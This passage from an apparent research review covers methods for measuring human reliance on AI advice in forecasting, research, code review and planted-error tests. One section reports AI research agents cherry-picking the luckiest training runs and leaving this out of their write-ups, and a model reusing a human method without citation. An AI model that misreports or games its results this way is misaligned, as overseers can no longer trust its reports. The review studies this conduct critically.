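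| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

On these figures, 33 of the 42 people with AI belonged to groups that did worse than the AI alone. The 42 averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without AI. The nine who used the AI to check a guess did worse than 25, the score for answering 50% every time. They may have used it to confirm what they already thought. Perspective-taking predicted accuracy among people with AI, but scores on reasoning tests did not.

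These results support only tentative conclusions. The two most striking groups have nine people each. Because teammates discussed the questions, their forecasts are not independent, and the nine best could have come from as few as three teams. Ming sorted people after the fact and describes the comparison as not causal. The study also didn't fix when people forecast relative to the market, so those who forecast later may have had more news or seen a better price. The study excluded one participant for a score of −0.005. An average of squares can't be negative, so this score points to an error in recording or scoring.

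The largest group's score is also puzzling. These 24 people supposedly copied the AI's answers, yet they scored 10.4, while even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1 alone. Either they copied less than the label suggests, or the AI gave them different forecasts from the ones it gave alone. A record of each person's first forecast, the AI's forecast and the revised forecast would have shown which. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will define the styles in advance and fix the time of the forecasts.

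Tiwari and colleagues used many more questions (4,974), but had no people revising their forecasts. The best of their four models had a Brier score of 0.0946, clearly worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Combining the existing forecasts with the models' lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was about as large but too uncertain to confirm. The models were fairly small and had no web search, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems. Still, an adviser can be less accurate than the person and deserve some weight if it tends to disagree in the right direction when the person is wrong.

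How much weight a model's forecast deserves depends on what the other forecast already contains. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in those with the most. A single average weight for all of a study's questions can hide over-reliance on some and under-reliance on others.

Some designs don't let the person choose how much weight to give the AI's advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. On six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. Its advantage over both the AI alone and the majority vote disappears when people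 and AI make nearly the same decisions. A team could use the method as a baseline for people who see the AI's advice. If those people do worse than the baseline, showing them the advice may have done harm.

### How good AI forecasters are now

How much weight an AI's forecast should get depends on how accurate the AI is, and AI accuracy has changed quickly. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up, in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The post gives a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, so the results are quite compatible with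 equal accuracy but don't prove it.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The AI systems and the superforecasters also did not answer the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

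Good Judgment also examines whether the AI systems are forecasting or just repeating market prices. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. This matters for a study of reliance because a participant who could see the same market would gain nothing from an AI that just repeats its prices.

The complaint about the old baseline is fair, but newer comparisons with live opponents support the same conclusion as ForecastBench. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Robert de Neufville,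 who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models were not close to the best humans, but he now thinks they are (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

Near-parity applies to ordinary questions about whether something will happen. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions in November 2026. Experimenters should therefore estimate the best weight separately for each kind of question.

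### Why under-reliance becomes the costlier mistake

As an AI improves, people lose more accuracy by ignoring it and less by copying it. Suppose a person's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 15 percentage points, and the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score is than with the best weighting of the two forecasts, for an AI that typically misses by 15 points and for one that typically misses by 5.

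| Weight on the AI | Loss if the AI misses by 15 points (best weight 0.5) | Loss if the AI misses by 5 points (best weight 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 0.01125 | 0.02025 |
| 0.4 | 0.00045 | 0.00625 |
| 1 (copy it) | 0.01125 | 0.00025 |

Ignoring the AI and copying it are equally bad with the weaker AI, but with the stronger one, the loss from ignoring it is 81 times the loss from copying it. A habit of moving 40% of the way toward the AI's answer, close to the average weights of advice in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, is nearly ideal with the weaker AI, but the loss is about 14 times as large with the stronger one. People who learned in 2024 how far to trust an AI and never updated would now rely on it too little.

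Assuming independent errors probably overstates the benefit of averaging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's errors with language models' on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that the two tend to err in the same direction. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it. In the example with the stronger AI, a correlation of one third between the errors is enough to raise the best weight on the AI to 1. Averaging in the person's forecast then adds nothing, and the person can help only by spotting particular questions on which the AI is wrong.

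Byun and Wilder also show why a sensible person might still hesitate to rely on the AI. Almost any new information in its forecasts is useful to people who know exactly how accurate it is. But if they know only that it is somewhat better than chance, and its errors overlap with theirs, they often can't find any positive weight to give its forecasts that is guaranteed to help. Participants in an experiment may therefore under-rely on the AI because they had no way of knowing how good it was. Showing them its record on resolved questions would distinguish this from stubbornness.

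### Questions that resolve too late or never

Experimenters can't wait to score a forecast for 2100, or a forecast about the effect of a policy that no government adopts. Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to reward, because a reward paid after the catastrophe motivates nobody. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers in such cases, most of which score a person's answer against other people's answers.

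Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is among the simplest ways to score forecasts before they resolve. The organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each group's members according to how close their median forecast is to another group's. If everyone expects the other group to be well informed and to try hard, the best way to match its median is to work out the right answer.

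Karger and colleagues compared three payment conditions among 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. In the first, people were paid regardless of accuracy. In the second, they were scored against what happened. In the third, they were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. People in the third condition were significantly more accurate than those in the first. They were slightly but not significantly less accurate than those in the second, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

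This is encouraging, though Lehmann points out that it wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably considered better informed, rather than another group like their own. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies not chosen, so the study could only demonstrate the procedure.

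A study of reliance can use the reference group's median in place of the outcome in the formula for the best weight. If the person starts at 40%, the AI says 70% and the reference group's median is 55%, the best weight is 0.5, and a person who moved to 60% went a little too far. The median avoids the random noise of a single yes-or-no outcome, so the team needs fewer questions to get a stable estimate. However, the estimate depends on the quality of the reference group, and more questions won't correct the group's consistent errors.

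Agreement scores also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two people earn a reward if they label a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Likewise, a forecaster who overrules the AI because of a fact the reference group doesn't know will lose points, and the experimenters will record a good decision as under-reliance.

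More elaborate scoring methods are meant to fix this. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It is hard to explain to participants, and most experiments have just told them that honest answers earn the most. That promise does make people more honest, but it would work just as well without the scoring rule. In a test of peer prediction, a related method, participants who played repeated rounds soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods yet.

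When checking every answer is possible but impractical, a better option is to check a random few and score those against the truth. This still rewards honesty as long as participants don't know which answers will be checked.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

Some forecasting errors are visible without any outcome or reference group, because the forecasts contradict each other. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. Alexander gives the example of an American election combined with the state of the economy. Either party can win with a good or a bad economy, and the probabilities of these four possibilities must add up to 100%.

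Suppose someone gives the Democrats a 55% chance of winning, and puts the chance of a bad economy at 40% if they win and 30% if they lose. The overall chance of a bad economy is then 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 30%, or 35.5%. If the person has separately said 25%, we can tell before the election that at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

Forecasts that contradict each other always get a worse total Brier score than some consistent set of forecasts would. A person who gives rain and no rain a 60% chance each has a total score of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each a 50% chance would lower the total to 0.50 in both cases, and lower scores are better.

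A study of reliance should compare a person's forecasts before and after the AI's advice. If the AI persuades this person to raise the chance of a bad economy under the Democrats from 40% to 70%, the overall chance of a bad economy should rise from 35.5% to 52%. Someone who leaves the overall chance at 35.5% has accepted the advice without working through what it implies. Experimenters can also give participants AI forecasts that contradict each other and see who notices. But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, as when someone gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance during a drought.

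Researchers can use simulated worlds to answer questions about causes by observing outcomes that will never occur in the real one. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like. They can then see how much the change mattered. A reliance study could do the same if its researchers are willing to assume that people treat an AI's advice about a game as they would its advice about the real world.

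### When everyone consults the same AI

Both reciprocal scoring and consistency checks depend on people thinking for themselves. Suppose the true chance of an event is 45%, but the AI forecasts 70%. A reference group working without AI has a median forecast of 45%. If the group's members consult the AI and move 60% of the way towards its forecast, their median becomes 60%. The table gives the squared distance between each of these medians and the forecasts of three participants who all started at 40%.

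| Participant | Final forecast | Distance from the group without AI (45%) | Distance from the group with the same AI (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the AI | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Moved two thirds of the way | 60% | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Copied the AI | 70% | 0.0625 | 0.0100 |

The first group's median happens to equal the true probability, so its column correctly ranks the person who ignored the AI first. Scored against the second group's median, that person comes last. This scoring rewards people who were misled as much as everyone else and would count the most accurate forecaster as under-relying.

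Consistency checks don't catch the mistake either. If the AI gives the event a 70% chance and its opposite 30%, everyone who copies both numbers will pass. An AI can produce thousands of perfectly consistent forecasts that all rest on the same wrong assumption.

Schoenegger and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. With the Bitcoin question excluded, individual forecasts from people with the poor assistant had a lower average error than the control group's (0.47 against 0.67), but the median of their forecasts had a higher error (0.28 against 0.15). The shared assistant may have made the worst guesses less extreme while shifting the group's forecasts in one direction. The evidence is weak, because with the Bitcoin question included, the poor-assistant group's median was the most accurate of the three groups.

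People and AI can also share a mistake without consulting each other. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One surprise doesn't prove that 5% was a bad forecast, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared error. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who corrected for it.

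Adding a second AI may not help. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* saw forecasts from two AI systems, the fitted weights in their final forecasts were 0.37 and 0.28 on the two systems' forecasts and 0.35 on their own first forecast. If both systems learned from much the same text and make the same mistake, that mistake enters the final forecast with a combined weight of 0.65.

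The practical remedy is to collect the reference group's forecasts before its members see any AI output, and to keep them away from market prices that the AI may have copied or influenced. This is getting harder, since even Good Judgment uses AI across its work, from writing questions to writing reports. A team can test its reference group by adding questions that resolve within weeks. If the best weight on the AI is about the same whether it is calculated from the group's median or from the outcomes, the group is a reasonable stand-in on questions of that kind. If the weight is much higher when calculated from the median, the group probably shares the AI's mistakes.

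## Research and long software projects judged by what happens later

Experimenters can record decisions about research or code now and score them later, as in a forecasting study. Unlike a forecast, which resolves whether or not anyone acts on it, research and code have an outcome to score only if somebody runs the proposed experiment, repeats the published study on new data, or puts the code through review, hidden tests and use. Experimenters therefore often have to fund that work as well as wait for the result.

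### Carrying out research ideas

People's opinion of an idea can change considerably once someone has carried it out. In an earlier study, experts reading research proposals about language models scored AI-generated ideas above those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

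Each researcher named the topics they preferred, and the team randomly assigned them an idea from those topics without revealing its source. The random assignment stopped researchers from picking the ideas that looked most promising. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know which ideas came from the AI, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

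| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead and finished behind, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). Counting every review separately gives p = 0.01, but four reviews of one project are not independent tests of the idea. It is therefore unclear whether the AI ideas were actually worse. People also spent less time carrying them out, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the human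 ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups' code and faithfulness to the original idea about equally, so lower effort probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

A study of reliance might ask laboratory heads to choose between an AI's idea and a colleague's, with the first reviews as the answer key. Choosing the AI's idea would then usually count as correct, and choosing the colleague's as under-reliance. The later scores, given after the ideas were carried out, don't support that key, but they aren't enough evidence for the opposite one either. The first scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. They mostly correlated weakly with the later scores, and the AI ideas that seemed more exciting on paper tended to be the less exciting ones in practice.

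At Si and colleagues' rates of $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and $50 per review, testing one idea cost about $2,900 before computing costs. Asking an AI model to predict the result would be far cheaper, but Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 12 leading language models were too optimistic about the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals. In 10 of 26 pairs in Li and Chen's *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge shown only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out. Some of those 10 preferences may have been right, but because nobody tested the rewrites, a study can't use the judge's choices as an answer key.

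An AI agent could also run the experiments instead of a person, but a project may then fail because of the agent's work rather than the idea. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a chain of AI agents. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

### Replicating published findings

A published finding can be checked later by a replication, in which researchers repeat the study on new data. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) used 30 social science replications whose results were not yet public. In April 2023, a group of 97 researchers traded contracts on whether each finding would replicate, and the closing price served as the market's probability. In the hybrid markets, they traded alongside AI agents, which were simple trading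 programs rather than language models. The agents were trained on 402 earlier replications using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published.

Seventeen of the 30 findings replicated. The agents trading alone gave every finding a better than even chance of replicating, so they were right 17 times. The hybrid markets were right 16 times. Chakravorti and colleagues emphasise the average distance between price and outcome, on which the hybrid markets did better than the agents in four of six fields. But the Brier scores calculated from the published prices are 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every finding a 50% chance. The agents' advice was so uninformative that people could hardly have gained by relying on it more or lost by ignoring it.

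Economists, sociologists and psychologists also had markets without agents, which covered 15 of the findings. On those findings, the human-only markets scored 0.244 and the hybrid markets 0.258, a difference too small to mean much with so few outcomes. These separate markets can't be used to measure how far any one trader followed the agents. The participants received the papers two days early, so the missing first answers could have been collected by asking each participant for a private probability before trading opened.

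Replications can also give the wrong answer. If each has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, about one real effect in ten will fail to replicate, and people who rightly trusted those findings will seem to have been wrong.

### Unpublished results as a hidden reference

Experimenters can avoid paying for the work if someone has already done it but not yet published the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar inputs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original submissions then reviewed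 the agent's papers.

Reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tended to drop promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the tabular-data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported results, so a reader could have checked every number, found nothing wrong and still accepted a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

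These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Either could have made them harsher. Si and colleagues' blind reviews avoid this problem, though a blind reviewer usually knows the question less well. The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. A person who followed its verdict would have been right about both papers, but so would someone who rejects everything, so two bad papers can't show whether following the AI reviewer is better than rejecting every paper.

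Before seeing any results, twelve coauthors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved all but one of these problems. A research group that acted on this expectation would have under-relied on the AI by doing the engineering itself, though it would have been right not to leave the conclusions to the AI.

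Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a similar test by the research group Epoch AI that produces a number instead of a review. Agents had to invent a training method, and the hidden reference was a recent human-made method that the models had not seen. The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the agent achieved:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{human method's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

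If the baseline scores 50, the human method 70 and the agent's method 53, the agent's method achieves 3/20, or 15%, of the human method's improvement over the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any agent, 15%, after an adjustment for its method's slower training. The other model, Fable 5, achieved no improvement.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its average by about 1.5 points, which in the example would look like 8% of the human gain. In its notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were misleading without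 being directly untrue.

A study of reliance could give participants such a write-up, with or without the logs, and ask whether they would build on the method. The experimenters would know from the hidden reference and a fresh set of runs whether participants should build on it. This design works less well for open questions, because an agent may reach a valid answer that differs from the unpublished one, and the experimenters would then wrongly count accepting it as over-reliance.

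The reference also stops being useful once AI models have learned it from their training data. By the time Epoch AI had finished, newer models had probably learned the human method this way. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without citing its source. Recruiting participants can take months, so a team should test shortly before the study begins whether the AI has already learned the answer.

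### What happens to code after people accept it

Software projects produce outcomes without an experimenter. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of the AI agents' pull requests it examined and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the accepted agent requests, 54.9% had not been revised.

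Merging a pull request is a decision to accept the work, but the outcome of that decision appears only later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular projects, most of them from the first half of 2025. Of the 4,505 agent requests they could track for a full 30 days, 22.9% were followed in that time by a change labelled "fix" that touched the same file. When people and a language model checked whether the later change repaired the earlier one, the figure fell to 4.5%, so skipping this check would have overstated the failure rate about fivefold.

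Over the same period, 3.7% of agent merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes arrived in the first week, and 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent. That makes the rate harder to interpret, since an agent that often repairs its own work will have more recorded failures than one whose mistakes nobody notices.

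Another possible outcome is how long the code stays unchanged, although code can also survive because nobody uses it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged requests and found that, at any given moment, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be modified than a human's. This is compatible with the higher rate of fixes, because only about 36% of the modifications to agents' code repaired bugs, while 38% improved the code or added features.

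The result also depends on whether the researchers count lines or requests. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project in which one request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The modification rate is then 91% by lines but 1% by requests. In the real data, the difference between agents and people was significant only when each request counted equally. The request is the natural unit for a study of reliance because it is what the maintainer decides on.

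However, it isn't always clear that a person decided anything. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. In other cases, people change the code before it is merged. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent requests and found substantive changes by both the agent and a person in 22%, and by a person alone in another 6%. If such code fails, the mistake may not be the AI's, so a team needs both the version the agent first submitted and the version that was merged. The team also can't calculate RAIR or RSR, because it has no record of what the maintainer would have written unaided.

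Hidden tests give a faster result. The experimenters write tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer sees, ask the reviewer to accept or reject the code, and then run the tests. But faulty tests, which can fail good code or pass bad code, are common even in well-known coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

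### Decisions made while a long task is running

The final outcome of a long project doesn't show which of a person's many decisions went wrong. Agents usually keep a trace, a record of their steps and reasons, and their supervisors rely on it as well as on the finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors using traces. Their three studies had 12 participants each and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, so the tasks were much shorter than a software project.

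In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held two. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive.

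The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The third study tested a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful in so small a study. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the new design look like a success.

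Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noticed that people changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working. In a software project that lasts weeks, work judged successful early on could later count as a failure even though the AI made no mistake. Experimenters should write down the requirements at the start and record the date of each change, so they can score each decision against the requirements that applied at the time.

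Experimenters should also record supervisors' decisions at several points in a project. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering questions. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through and went unseen for another 67% of the run's length. A supervisor who approved such a project at the halfway point would be approving work that already contained the error, before any failure was visible.

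In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Such evidence helps with strategy grading because it indicates whether the person could have caught the error at the time. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. If successful runs contain apparent contradictions just as often, a supervisor who stopped at every one would reject a lot of good work.

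### Rejected work has no outcome

Suppose people review 100 AI outputs, accept 80 and reject 20, and 8 of the accepted ones later fail. The failure rate among accepted outputs is 10%, but nobody learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked, because they are never used. This selective outcome problem also affects lenders, who see whether borrowers repay but never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have.

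The table shows how much depends on those 20 outputs. The last two columns compare the reviewers' correct decisions with the deference baseline.

| Rejected outputs that would have worked | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted | Reviewers' correct decisions | Correct if they accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 72 (0%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 92 | 72 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 82 (12%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 82 | 82 |
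| 20 of 20 | 20 of 92 (22%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 72 | 92 |

This study can't measure under-reliance, which could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. The over-reliance rate is also unknown, because the experimenters can count the 8 bad outputs that people accepted but don't know how many bad outputs there were in total. The records are consistent with reviewers having improved 20 of the AI's decisions or having made 20 worse.

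Studies of merged code follow only the code that maintainers accepted, so results like the 4.5% from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues can't show whether maintainers reject too much. Counting every rejection as the agent's error wouldn't solve this. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which is based on 717 requests inspected by hand, warns that rejections may reflect a project's workflow or reasons that nobody wrote down. For example, another developer may have already solved the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent requests were clear failures by the agent. The other 64.3% weren't necessarily good code, since a request that came too late may also have had a bug.

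The remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected work. Si and colleagues in effect did this with research ideas, which they assigned without regard to the ideas' initial scores from reviewers. If they had carried out only the ideas that reviewers liked best, they could not have found out how poorly those scores predicted results.

In a small study, carrying out only a sample of the rejected outputs is not enough. If the team carries out 5 of the 20 and 3 work, the best estimate is that 12 of the 20 would have worked, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 18. The team would do better to carry out all 20. For research ideas at Si and colleagues' rates, that would cost about $57,000 before computing costs, compared with $14,000 for 5.

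Sampling the rejected outputs is most useful when there are many of them and each takes little work to try, as with small code changes. Suppose people accept 800 of 1,000 changes, 80 of those fail, and the team tries a random 50 of the 200 rejected ones. If 30 of the 50 work, about 120 of the 200 would have worked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 96 to 144. People therefore rejected about 14% of the good changes (12% to 17%) and accepted about 50% of the bad ones (43% to 59%). If an engineer needs three hours to update and test each rejected change, testing the sample takes 150 hours, compared with 600 for all 200.

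The team can also sample some kinds of rejected work more heavily, such as changes whose loss would be expensive, if it corrects for this afterwards. The estimated number of rejected outputs that would have worked is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *y* is 1 if an output worked and 0 if it didn't, and *π* is the chance that the team had of selecting it. A success from a group with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four.

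After the reviewer has made the decision, the rejected outputs that the team tries should be selected at random. If reviewers can nominate candidates, they will probably leave out the ones they consider hopeless, for which an unexpected success would be most informative. The people who carry out the work shouldn't know which outputs a reviewer rejected, or they may put less effort into them.

Some rejected code is too risky to release. The team can run it in an isolated copy of the system, but failures that appear only after months of real use won't show up there. Rejected code would then look better than accepted code, and the reviewers would seem more prone to under-reliance than they are. To make the comparison fair, the team has to run a sample of the accepted code in the same isolated copy and score both by the failures found there.

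## Planting known errors

Experimenters who plant an error in an AI's output know where the mistake is before anyone sees it, so they don't have to wait for an outcome or pay to carry out rejected work. A team might take an AI-written literature review, change the size of one trial from 240 patients to 420, and see whether reviewers notice. This gives the team an answer key for that claim, but not for any natural errors in the review, which are those the AI made by itself.

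### How to plant an error

In outline, the team should:

1. Start from an output that it has good reason to believe is sound.
2. Change one thing in a copy and keep the original as an unchanged twin.
3. Ask someone who didn't write the error to confirm that it is wrong and that participants could find it with the materials they will have.
4. Hide the altered copy among ordinary outputs, and show each participant only one of the twins.
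5. Record whether participants point to the error and, separately, what they do with the output.

Comparing the altered copy with its twin, which lacks the planted error, shows how much of people's suspicion is due to that error. If 60% of people who see the altered copy reject it and 20% of people who see the twin reject it, some of the first group would probably have rejected the twin too. Asking people to say what is wrong also helps, since a reviewer who rejects the altered copy for its clumsy style hasn't caught the error.

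Finding a sound output is harder than it seems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran CriticGPT, an AI model trained to criticise answers, on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much in only 6% of cases. If the twin has a flaw that the team missed, the study will count a false alarm whenever a participant notices it.

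In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) says the altered text should differ from the verified text by exactly one fact, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a difference in the response. The verified text in Lavinda's pilot describes a student's synthesis of adipic acid with a yield of 55.5%. One altered version raises the mass of the product from 2.20 to 4.80 grams, which is 121% of the maximum the reaction could produce. Another changes 2.75 millilitres of the starting material to 2.75 litres.

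Three of the five altered versions broke the pilot's rule. For example, the version with a wrong melting point also called the product "pure", and the one with too little hydrogen peroxide gave a volume and a chemical ratio that contradicted each other. A reviewer could catch that contradiction without realising there was too little peroxide.

Lavinda tested the free version of ChatGPT, but the design would work with people too. When asked only to evaluate the results, ChatGPT found three of the five errors. It found all five after the user wrote that a teaching assistant had looked at the results and thought something was wrong. The same challenge also led ChatGPT to raise unfounded doubts about the sound results in the unaltered version, although it kept the correct yield. Without that version, the challenge would have looked purely beneficial. Lavinda ran each version once, so the pilot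 demonstrates the design but can't give reliable rates.

The pilot also shows why experimenters need to record whether participants detect an error separately from what they do about it. In the version with litres, ChatGPT eventually identified the wrong unit, but it still gave a yield of 51.2% for the corrected amount instead of 55.5%. A participant might likewise spot a wrong number in a report but replace it with another wrong number, or approve the report anyway.

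A single changed fact can test different skills, depending on where the team changes it. If the team changes 240 patients to 420 in the literature review's text but not in a table, participants can find the error by reading carefully. If the team changes the number everywhere, participants have to open the cited trial. The team should decide which skill it wants to measure.

Errors also have to be believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, used mistakes an AI might plausibly make, such as misreading the task or generalising too far. Every participant saw the same AI plan and draft for a given task, so differences in the output couldn't explain differences between people. But each task had its own type of error, so the study couldn't compare how easily people catch different types.

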